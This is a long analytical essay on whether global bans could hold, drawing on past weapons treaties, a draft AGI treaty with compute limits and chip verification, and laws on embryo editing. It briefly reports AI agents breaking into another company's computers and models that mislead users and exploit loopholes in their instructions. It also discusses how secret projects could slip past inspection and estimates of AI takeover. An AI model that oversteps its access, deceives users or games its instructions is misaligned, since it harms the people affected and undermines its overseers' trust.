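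Chlorine is also an everyday industrial chemical, so no government could ban it outright. Small amounts of more toxic agents are another problem, because inspectors who can count thousands of tonnes of gas in a depot are unlikely to find a few grams that a government wants to hide. Russia completed the destruction of its declared stocks in 2017. The following year, according to the British government, Russian agents used a nerve agent in an attempt to kill a former spy in England.

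Even a private group can make a chemical weapon. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with its own chemists and a great deal of money, released sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had earlier tried and failed to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons. A technology may therefore be much harder for a small group to use than its basic science suggests, but a group that keeps trying may find one that works.

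### Recombinant DNA

Scientists began combining DNA from different species in the early 1970s. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. Researchers appear to have complied, although no law required them to.

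About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced a moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety rules that were stricter for experiments expected to be more dangerous. They still ruled out a few experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. It began to relax the guidelines within three years, and by the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed no special precautions.

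The rules were relaxed for two reasons that are hard to separate. Experiments suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria were too weak to spread outside the lab, so the danger seemed much smaller than scientists had feared. The research had also become commercially valuable. Genentech, founded in 1976, used it to make human insulin, which American regulators approved in 1982. If the early experiments had shown serious danger, the rules might have lasted longer despite the money at stake.

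Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on a pause quickly when there are few of them and they expect it to be short. It is much weaker evidence about whether a ban can last, because the full moratorium lasted only seven months and the organisers meant it to be temporary. The organisers also left the genetic modification of people off the agenda. Many countries later banned it, along with human cloning, under separate laws.

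### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603, they brought the main gunmaking towns under their control and required a licence for new orders, and production fell. Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* made this famous as a case of a country deliberately returning to the sword. Dafoe gives a similar account, in which gunsmiths were paid not to work, and Verfassungsblog lists a 250-year ban on firearms among its examples of restraint.

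Later historians doubt that Japan gave up guns at all. Feudal lords kept them in their armouries, and David Howell's research shows that villagers owned many, which they used to protect crops from boar and deer. The government licensed and counted these weapons but didn't abolish them. Japan had no major wars for two centuries after 1638, so its rulers had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. Peace probably explains at least as much of the decline as the controls do.

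Japan therefore illustrates how a government can limit a technology for a long time if it controls a few producers and faces no military threat. It is a poor example of a durable ban on a technology that people badly wanted.

### When bans hold

The cases differ most obviously in what a violator needs. A nuclear weapon requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either usually takes large plants that are visible to satellites and foreign suppliers who may reveal the programme, whereas a biological weapons programme can use ordinary laboratory equipment. This is probably a major reason other countries caught most secret nuclear programmes early, while the Soviet biological programme went on for 17 years.

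Bans also last longer when few people can profit from breaking them. Nerve gas has almost no commercial market, so chemical companies had little to lose by accepting inspections. Recombinant DNA was expected to yield profitable medicines, and the restrictions on it soon weakened. But private investors are also easy to scare off. Verfassungsblog describes how people in England apparently neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A weakly enforced law may stop a company that needs outside money and legal customers, even if it would not stop a military.

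Countries accept a ban more easily when they have a substitute for the banned technology. Germany, Japan and South Korea could probably build nuclear weapons, but American protection gives them much of the same security. Narang warns that they might reconsider going without their own weapons if that protection became unreliable. SIPRI reports that several European countries are already looking to France and Britain for nuclear protection to supplement America's. A ban can therefore weaken because the substitute gets worse, even if the technology stays the same.

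*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) adds that arms control is harder when many actors can get the technology, or when one country's violation gives others a reason to follow. Clear lines between what is allowed and forbidden make it easier. The NPT has a fairly clear line, since a country either has a bomb or doesn't, though a civilian enrichment plant can bring a country close to having one. The line is much less clear in biology, where research on defending against a germ can look almost the same as research on using it as a weapon.

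Some of these conditions favor a ban on AGI, and others don't. AGI developers need scarce chips, as bomb makers need enriched uranium, but they can expect far larger profits than anyone ever made from recombinant DNA. Augmentation would need only biological laboratories, which are common and have many legitimate uses.

None of the three weapons treaties needed a totalitarian government to enforce it, and the largest known violation was in a closed one-party state that could keep tens of thousands of employees quiet. This counts against the idea that only tyranny can restrain a technology. But the treaties remained in place despite failures that would defeat a ban on AGI, and these cases don't show how much more intrusive enforcement would have to be to prevent such failures.

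### Limits of the historical record

None of the three weapons treaties is 60 years old, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban can last a century. A ban with a 0.5 percent annual risk of failure has a 76 percent chance of lasting 56 years, and one with a 1 percent annual risk has a 57 percent chance. Because the safer ban is only about 1.3 times as likely to last that long, a 56-year record does little to show which level of risk a ban carries. Yet over 200 years, the safer ban would have a 37 percent chance of lasting and the other only 13 percent.

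According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major non-nuclear arms control agreements since the Second World War have required verification. They are the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which has since collapsed. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of inspections from the effects of military value, cost and great-power support.

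The known cases are also not a fair sample. The true failure rate of past bans could be higher than the recorded one, because undetected violations are counted as compliance. The world learned for certain about South Africa's bombs only because its government announced them in 1993. But successes may be overlooked too, since, as Verfassungsblog pointed out, people forget the weapons that nobody built.

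The most important limit of these precedents is that all three treaties dealt with weapons that already existed, while an AGI ban would have to prevent the first AGI from being built. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing an invention should be easier than preventing copies of it. Invention needs capital, educated people, the rule of law and a prospect of profit, which countries that defy international rules often lack. Copying is simpler because the design already exists and is known to work.

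This argument is reasonable for a technology that is still far off, but less reasonable for one that many companies are close to building. By 2026 AI developers had the money, the staff and most of the methods, so a ban would have to stop them from taking the last steps. The Soviet biologists also did original research in secret, with state money in place of profit, so a closed country can sometimes innovate under a ban.

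Banning a technology before anyone has it also changes who can enforce the rules. The NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and use their power to stop others from getting any. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, describes the treaty's central bargain as a promise by other states not to arm if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament. Many members resent how little the nuclear powers have done to disarm. A ban on AGI for every country would avoid that complaint, but the countries best able to enforce it would also give up the most, and they would have to accept inspections that the NPT did not require of the five.

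## How a global ban on AGI would work and what would weaken it

A ban on AGI could work mainly by controlling the specialised chips used to train AI, because only a few companies can make them. But better algorithms let developers train equally capable AI with fewer chips, so a lasting ban would also have to stop research, which is much harder to monitor. By late 2026 prominent AI researchers and some politicians were calling for a slowdown, a pause or a ban, but the United States and China had agreed only to talk.

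### The most detailed proposal

Scher and colleagues published the most complete plan, a draft treaty, in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country. At first the two would be the only members of its Executive Council, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that coordinates inspections. Only countries that joined could go on buying AI chips.

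The treaty would forbid superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so they would limit training compute, which is easier to measure:

| Training compute | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week |
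| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than two years |

The H100 is a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, and the times assume that the chips run at half their top speed.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the maximum. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit. Developers have released many of these for anyone to download, so the treaty wouldn't require their recall. It would instead forbid anyone to train an existing model further using more than 10^23 FLOP.

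To train a model between the two limits, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the work on site and in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total computing power, would have to keep them at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these chips. Large data centres could stay in place under their current owners, but owners of smaller collections might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, and owners would have to switch off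 any whose use nobody could verify.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is practical because a few companies control the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too. The council could also cap the number of new chips made each year, to stop a country from stockpiling them and then leaving the treaty.

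The treaty would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or makes the ban harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If these failed, coalition members could disrupt its AI project, possibly through sabotage or a military strike. That threat would be credible against a small country but much less so against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons and either could block the council's decisions. Each would have to rely mainly on its own spies to catch the other cheating, and on the other's fear that getting caught would restart the race.

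Scher and colleagues expect partial pauses to gain between six months and a couple of years, and think a full halt may need to last decades. It would end once researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems, experts agreed on methods for aligning superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They say it is hard to predict whether the halt would hold that long. They think leaders might one day suspect a secret project elsewhere and have to decide whether to drop the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

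### What inspectors could check

The parts of the ban differ greatly in how easy they are to verify:

| What inspectors would check | Main methods | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres are | Satellites, power use, sales records | Fairly easy above 10,000 chips |
| Where small groups of chips are | Sales records, police, whistleblowers | Uncertain at 1,000 chips, hard below 100 |
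| What known chips are doing | Cameras, repeating some of the work, devices attached to chips | Possible with enough access |
| Whether people are doing banned research | Interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Hardest |

The 16-chip limit is far below the smallest number of chips that foreign intelligence agencies could expect to find. Enforcing it would depend on each government searching its own territory honestly, and a government that wanted a secret project could sabotage the search.

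Checking chips at a known site is easier but requires great precision. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a system in which the operator records everything its chips do. Inspectors then repeat a sample of the work and check that any unaccounted-for chip time is too short to train a prohibited model. Under the assumptions behind the treaty's limits, one H100 would take about 280,000 hours to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. At a site with 10,000 chips, an operator who could hide 1 percent of their time would reach it in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have to account for well over 99 percent of the chips' time.

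Repeating the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think restricting how much data can flow between groups of chips is more promising. A group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could set this up with small changes to existing technology and without seeing anyone's code. Another option is to fit each chip with a tamper-proof device that checks the chip's activity against what the operator declared. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

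They were fairly optimistic even though most of the methods they studied needed years of development, because inspectors with physical access to data centres can often make up for missing technology. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. These obstacles matter less for a ban on AGI, which would mainly target large data centres.

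### How better algorithms would weaken the limits

Even perfect control of chips would not stop AI from improving, because training methods could still become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer who stays under a fixed computation limit can do the equivalent of 243 times as much training after five years (3^5). If the ban slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.3 a year, the increase would be about fourfold (1.3^5 ≈ 3.7).

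| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 243 times | 59,000 times | 3.5 billion times | No longer meaningful |
| 1.3 times | 3.7 times | 14 times | 190 times | 500,000 times |
| 1.05 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 11 times |

Efficiency can't triple every year forever, so the largest figures serve only as a warning about compounding. But even if efficiency grew by a factor of just 1.3 a year, a ban that looks safe over five years would look hopeless over fifty. To keep the total gain below tenfold for fifty years, a ban would have to hold yearly progress under 5 percent.

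The coalition could lower the limits to compensate, but it couldn't keep doing so for long. If efficiency tripled every year, one H100 would be as useful after two and a half years as all 16 unmonitored chips were at the start. If efficiency grew by a factor of 1.3 a year, this would take about ten and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be morally wrong to try, so they included a ban on research, though they say they are not excited about restricting it.

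Progress may also be faster now than the historical average. Cotra's reading of METR's Anthropic study implies that algorithms there are improving at least twice as fast as before, which would mean a ninefold gain each year (3^2), or 59,000-fold over five years. But that is the pace at a leading company with huge computing resources and the best AI, and a ban would take away much of both.

Limits on chips would slow research too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose people's work and computing power matter equally in finding better algorithms, as in Cotra's calculation. A research group that went from 160,000 H100s to 16 would have a ten-thousandth of the computing power and make discoveries a hundredth as fast (√10,000 = 100). If it had been tripling the efficiency of its algorithms every year, it would now improve it by about 1 percent a year. Nobody knows whether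 such a simple formula holds over such a large range, and many small groups would together make more progress than one. But the calculation suggests that strict control of chips would achieve part of what the research ban is meant to achieve.

A single discovery could invalidate this calculation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would make 16 chips as useful as 115, perhaps with no warning. A different approach to AI might need so little computation that limits on chips wouldn't matter. Inspectors would struggle to detect either one in advance, because a few people could do the early work on ordinary computers.

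### Other ways a ban could fail

Once AI can automate much of AI research, controlling training isn't enough, because people could use AI to find the better algorithms that the treaty is meant to prevent. If AI makes each researcher three times as productive, a hidden team of 100 people can do the work of 300. METR's findings suggest that this problem had begun to matter by November 2026. Governments would also have to control how people run AI, which would be more intrusive than controlling training.

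Aguirre's 2025 proposal would deal with part of this problem. It would set hard caps on the computing power used to run AI as well as to train it, with some of the enforcement built into the chips. It would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Caps on running AI could stop someone from using thousands of copies of an existing model for research, but they would affect far more of the economy than limits on training.

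Cheaper chips would make a ban harder to enforce even if each chip were no more useful. If the price of computing power halved every three years, the equivalent of 16 H100s would cost about $50,000 after ten years instead of $500,000. Many more people and small companies would then be close to the limit, and police would have many more purchases to check. A cap on chip production would keep prices higher, but also for everyone who uses AI legally.

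These changes would also make hidden projects harder to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project needs four years to succeed and inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding it each year. It has about a 6 percent chance of going undetected (0.5^4). If better algorithms cut the time needed to one year, that chance rises to 50 percent. With five such projects, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 28 to 97 percent. The ban's annual probability of failure would therefore rise over time, and a ban that had worked for a decade could fail quickly even if inspectors tried just as hard.

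Political support could fade as well. If the ban worked, there would be no disaster to remind people why they needed it, while companies could still see how much money they might make by ending it. New leaders in Washington or Beijing might not share their predecessors' fears. A conflict over Taiwan would be especially dangerous for the ban, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the rules and accept inspections without signing, as it already does with the NPT. But a dispute about something else can end an arms agreement, as happened with New START.

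If the ban collapsed, the damage would depend on how many chips remained. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, so most data centres would stay in place and a country that quit could soon start training new models. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That would give other countries far more time to respond, but people would lose most of the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to allow existing AI to make the treaty easier to accept.

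### The alternative of a managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can't hold off superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready.

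*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes AI advancing quickly in the early 2030s. The two countries then pause in the mid-2030s, when models are as capable as human geniuses, to do alignment research before deploying millions of these AIs. Plan A therefore allows AGI in the 2030s and delays only what comes after it.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Prohibited | Allowed in the 2030s |
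| Superintelligence | Prohibited until safe, possibly for decades | Around 2040 |
| Chips | Monitored, with possible limits on production | Monitored, with rapid growth |
| Unmonitored chips | Groups of up to 16 | About 1.5 percent of the total |

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still roughly doubles every year during this slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

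Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips than a ban can. If a country had ten million H100s and inspectors could track 98.5 percent of them, 150,000 would be untracked. A secret project with that many chips might produce the most powerful AI in the world under a ban, but under Plan A it would probably stay well behind the legal projects, which would have far more chips and could help defend against it. The plan assumes that countries would need about ten years to build up enough untrackable computing power to escape the deal, which is roughly how long the slowdown lasts.

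Doubts about how long any treaty can last are another reason Plan A calls for a delay. *Executive summary*, an outside account of the plan, explains that the START treaties on nuclear weapons collapsed after thirty years. On this reasoning, if an AI treaty did the same, the race would restart in worse conditions, so building superintelligence earlier and under control would be better. The plan's authors are still sympathetic to a full halt, which they call Plan S. They think the choice depends on how stable a US-China deal would be and how hard alignment is.

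This argument supports the claim that a durable ban is unlikely, but the thirty-year record of one set of treaties is weak evidence. The argument also gives no reason to prefer ten years to thirty. If alignment takes 25 years to solve, a 30-year treaty would be long enough, while Plan A's timetable would be far too short.

Plan A may also make a collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the deal would pause software progress from about 2030 while computing power kept growing, to about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040. If the deal broke down, developers could use all of those chips to improve AI at once, and an intelligence explosion would be much faster than in 2030. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because chip production would continue but the council could limit it.

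The schedule already looks late. It assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030 and that verification technology would take one or two years to develop, but four months after publishing it, the same group expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. One reader of the announcement objected that political leaders would have to accept the group's whole view of AI and China by 2028, although most politicians don't connect the two issues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, December 1, 2026) called for pausing AI research as soon as possible, then negotiating either Plan A or a full halt. If China refused both, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

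### Support for a slowdown, a pause or a ban

Tens of thousands of people had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but in 2026 AI company employees mostly called for weaker measures. In July, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, staff at the leading companies published an open letter asking for tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) quotes a count of 1,095 signatures, about 4 percent of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 percent at Anthropic alone.

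According to Fortune (2026), the staff wanted governments involved because otherwise no company could be sure that its rivals had slowed down too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks one company could still usefully go first. It would stop trying to make its AI more capable, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume capability work if nobody followed. The company would lose much less from this short pause than from an unconditional one, and would test whether rivals are willing to stop.

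In September, two senior figures at AI companies also called for a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, but that progress would still seem fast.

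Paul Christiano went further in November. He heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and about a 10 percent chance that AI takes over in that time. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence while it was being developed, and the companies could no longer risk stopping even if they saw it going wrong. Companies might meet his condition for ending the pause within a few years.

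The most serious attempt at a permanent ban is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 23. It would prohibit superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The bill defines superintelligence to include AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so it would also ban AGI. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also require the United States to seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere else.

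Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight.

The public may be more favourable. Aguirre says that overwhelming majorities in polls want slower, more careful development and don't want AI that would replace them at work. But people can support a slowdown in principle without giving anything up. A ban on AGI would have visible costs, including large losses for anyone with savings in technology companies, and could lose support once people felt them.

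Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Washington in late September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that they set up a regular dialogue, which was to meet by November. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) described a second agreement, for a channel the countries can use to tell each other about AI incidents. The dialogue is less ambitious than its name suggests, because the two leaders simply agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

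Neither agreement limits what anyone may build. Arms control often starts with talks and information exchanges, and Scher and colleagues expect their treaty to grow from steps like these. But their draft requires foreign inspectors in every large data centre, and the two governments are very far from accepting that.

### The case against a ban

Amodei wants a slowdown but opposes a ban or even a pause. In his second essay, from November 2026, he called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on the choices developers and societies make. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next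 one.

Lifland's group modelled the full waiting period and found that it would delay AI that can take over AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also postponed a training run. Lifland's group estimates that this six-week postponement delays dangerous AI by only two or three days, because other research continued. These measures could be enough if making superintelligence safe takes a few extra months, but they are far too small if it takes many years, as Lifland believes.

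Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a strong argument against an American ban but a weaker one against a global treaty, which would bind China too. The Journal notes that American officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown could give China a decisive advantage. A treaty would resolve this concern only if verification worked. A ban that China could secretly break would be worse for the United States than no ban, and Chinese leaders could reason the same way about the Americans.

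Even a ban that everybody obeyed would delay AGI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose AGI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the world's total, but has a 10 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss from building it is 800 million lives, so a delay that removed the danger would save lives overall if it lasted less than about 27 years. If the risk is only 2 percent, the limit is about five years, so decades of prohibition are hard to defend to someone who thinks the risk is small. The limit would be much longer if future generations were counted, and shorter if the delay didn't fully remove the danger.

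Some opponents also think a ban would slow safety research, because researchers can't study the faults of powerful AI before it exists. Scher and colleagues would reply that today's models already mislead users and exploit loopholes in their instructions, so researchers have plenty of problems to work on.

One argument against a pause is that it might last too long. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) claims that AI progress depends on a flow of investment that would be very difficult to restart, so a pause would turn into a long AI winter. It also claims that never building superintelligence would be worse than accepting a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), who wants dangerous AI stopped soon, finds the fear of a permanent pause strange. *Live disagreements with people around me* says people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and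 compares the worry to refusing to let someone put out a fire on your clothes in case you can never get warm again.

Grace is probably right that no pause would become permanent by accident. Investors could return within a few years of a ban ending, and the chips, published research and many of the models would still exist. But while a ban lasted, private companies couldn't raise hundreds of billions of dollars for an illegal project. The main long-term threats to the ban would therefore be state projects and algorithms good enough to make such sums unnecessary.

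## What a global ban on intelligence augmentation would have to stop

To enforce a ban on augmentation, governments would have to police fertility clinics, genetic testing and research on inherited disease, all of which have legitimate uses. They couldn't rely on controlling one scarce product, as they could with chips in a ban on AGI. They probably couldn't stop every attempt, but they could miss many and still prevent strong augmentation, because each violation would produce only a few children.

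### What the law forbids now

The strictest laws cover heritable editing, which means starting a pregnancy with an embryo, egg or sperm whose DNA someone has changed. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020) collected extracts from the relevant laws and guidelines around the world in *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6*. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of those researchers, reports that 75 of 106 countries prohibited heritable editing, though five of these allowed possible exceptions. Three had unclear rules, 28 had no relevant policy, and none permitted it. Twenty-nine European countries have also signed the Oviedo Convention, a binding treaty that prohibits it.

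This is an unusual degree of agreement, but 75 countries are less than 40% of the world's total. The rules are also much looser for editing embryos in a laboratory without starting a pregnancy. Only 23 of the 106 countries prohibited that, four of them with exceptions, while 11 explicitly permitted it and 56 had no policy. Researchers can therefore develop most of the technique legally.

The United States blocks trials of heritable embryo editing through a paragraph Congress adds to the yearly law that funds the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not through a permanent ban. The FDA must approve any trial of a new treatment. Under the 2026 version of the paragraph, in U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, an application to use embryos with a heritable genetic modification "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the FDA can't approve it. Congress has renewed the paragraph every year for about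 a decade, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a House bill for 2027, which passed in June, also includes it. If Congress left it out, the FDA could consider applications.

Most of these rules don't affect embryo selection, which adds no new DNA. No federal law in the United States forbids clinics from selecting embryos for intelligence. British clinics can't do so, because the law limits embryo testing to medical purposes such as avoiding serious inherited disease. Germany allows testing only when there is a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. Britain also bars clinics from using laboratory-grown eggs or sperm in fertility treatment, but the United States has no law specifically about them. It isn't clear whether the American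 rule on heritable modification would cover an embryo produced by many rounds of selection, since nobody would have edited its DNA.

Three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing in the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025). They repeated the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news reports about companies that hoped to edit embryos. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, give three reasons for waiting: little medical need, unproven safety, and unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

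Better techniques could remove the second reason and weaken the first. Countries all agree that heritable editing should not go ahead yet, but *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing* (2021) predicts that they will probably diverge if it proves safe and effective. The present agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep forbidding a method that worked.

### Cloning and the first edited babies

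Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries later banned human cloning. Thirty years later, there is still no confirmed human clone. A company linked to the Raëlian sect announced one in 2002 but never produced evidence.

Bans on human cloning probably deserve only part of the credit for the absence of confirmed human clones. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two surviving babies. Few parents would accept such odds, and most have no reason to prefer a clone to an ordinary child. The United States never passed a federal ban on human cloning, and nobody has confirmed a clone there either, so low demand and high risk may have been enough to prevent it.

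Heritable editing has already been done in a country that prohibited it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV, which their father carried. A third child was born later. At the time, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, China, India, Ireland and Japan all prohibited the practice through guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws and easier to change. A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice and sentenced him to three years in prison. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo, with up to seven years in prison.

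Scientists around the world condemned the experiment. According to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, several of the field's leaders responded by calling for a moratorium on heritable editing but still supported laboratory research on embryos.

No regulator stopped He Jiankui's project before the twins were born. The world found out mainly because he wanted recognition and was preparing to announce the results. A doctor who wanted only a fee, working for parents who wanted privacy, would have good reason to keep quiet.

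The violation didn't lead to many others. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* still counted only three known gene-edited children in 2026, after about a billion more births. *How to Make Superbabies* says all three were healthy six years later, though nobody has published an independent medical examination.

Neither cloning nor He Jiankui's embryo editing is a good test of a ban on augmentation, because no government has yet had to forbid a safe procedure that would make a child much more intelligent. Cloning offered parents little, and the editing was unsafe and was meant to prevent an infection that doctors could already prevent in other ways.

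### Companies and their customers

Parents can already buy a weak form of augmentation. *How to Make Superbabies* identifies Heliospect as the first company to offer embryo selection specifically for enhancement, with an expected gain of 3 to 7 IQ points. Nucleus Genomics, another American company, launched a $5,999 service in June 2025 that covers intelligence along with disease risk, eye colour and baldness. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticises the service as marketing that goes well beyond the science. Customers can't easily judge this, because they can't find out how clever a child from another embryo would have been.

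Companies that want to edit embryos have had more trouble. Bootstrap Bio, in California, stopped work in late 2025 because it couldn't interest enough investors. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, closed after about four months when its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that in September the company was testing its technique for repairing disease genes.

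The best-funded is Preventive, a San Francisco company that has raised about $30 million from backers including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It says it wants only to prevent disease. One of its founders also runs Conception, the company trying to grow human eggs, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley's race to produce genetically engineered humans*. The same people and money can therefore advance two of the routes to strong augmentation.

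These companies have looked for ways around American restrictions. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Origin Genomics promises to operate only in the United States, but that Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal rule. Legislators wrote those laws to give seriously ill patients access to experimental drugs, so they probably don't cover embryos.

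Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The Independent and KQED describe embryo editing as legal there, but Business Standard (2025) says only that the country permits research, which would not by itself allow anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of Nucleostream, said at a 2025 conference in Berkeley that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. The three organisations that want a moratorium estimate that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. If both estimates are right, a company could produce a baby long before anyone knew whether the method was safe.

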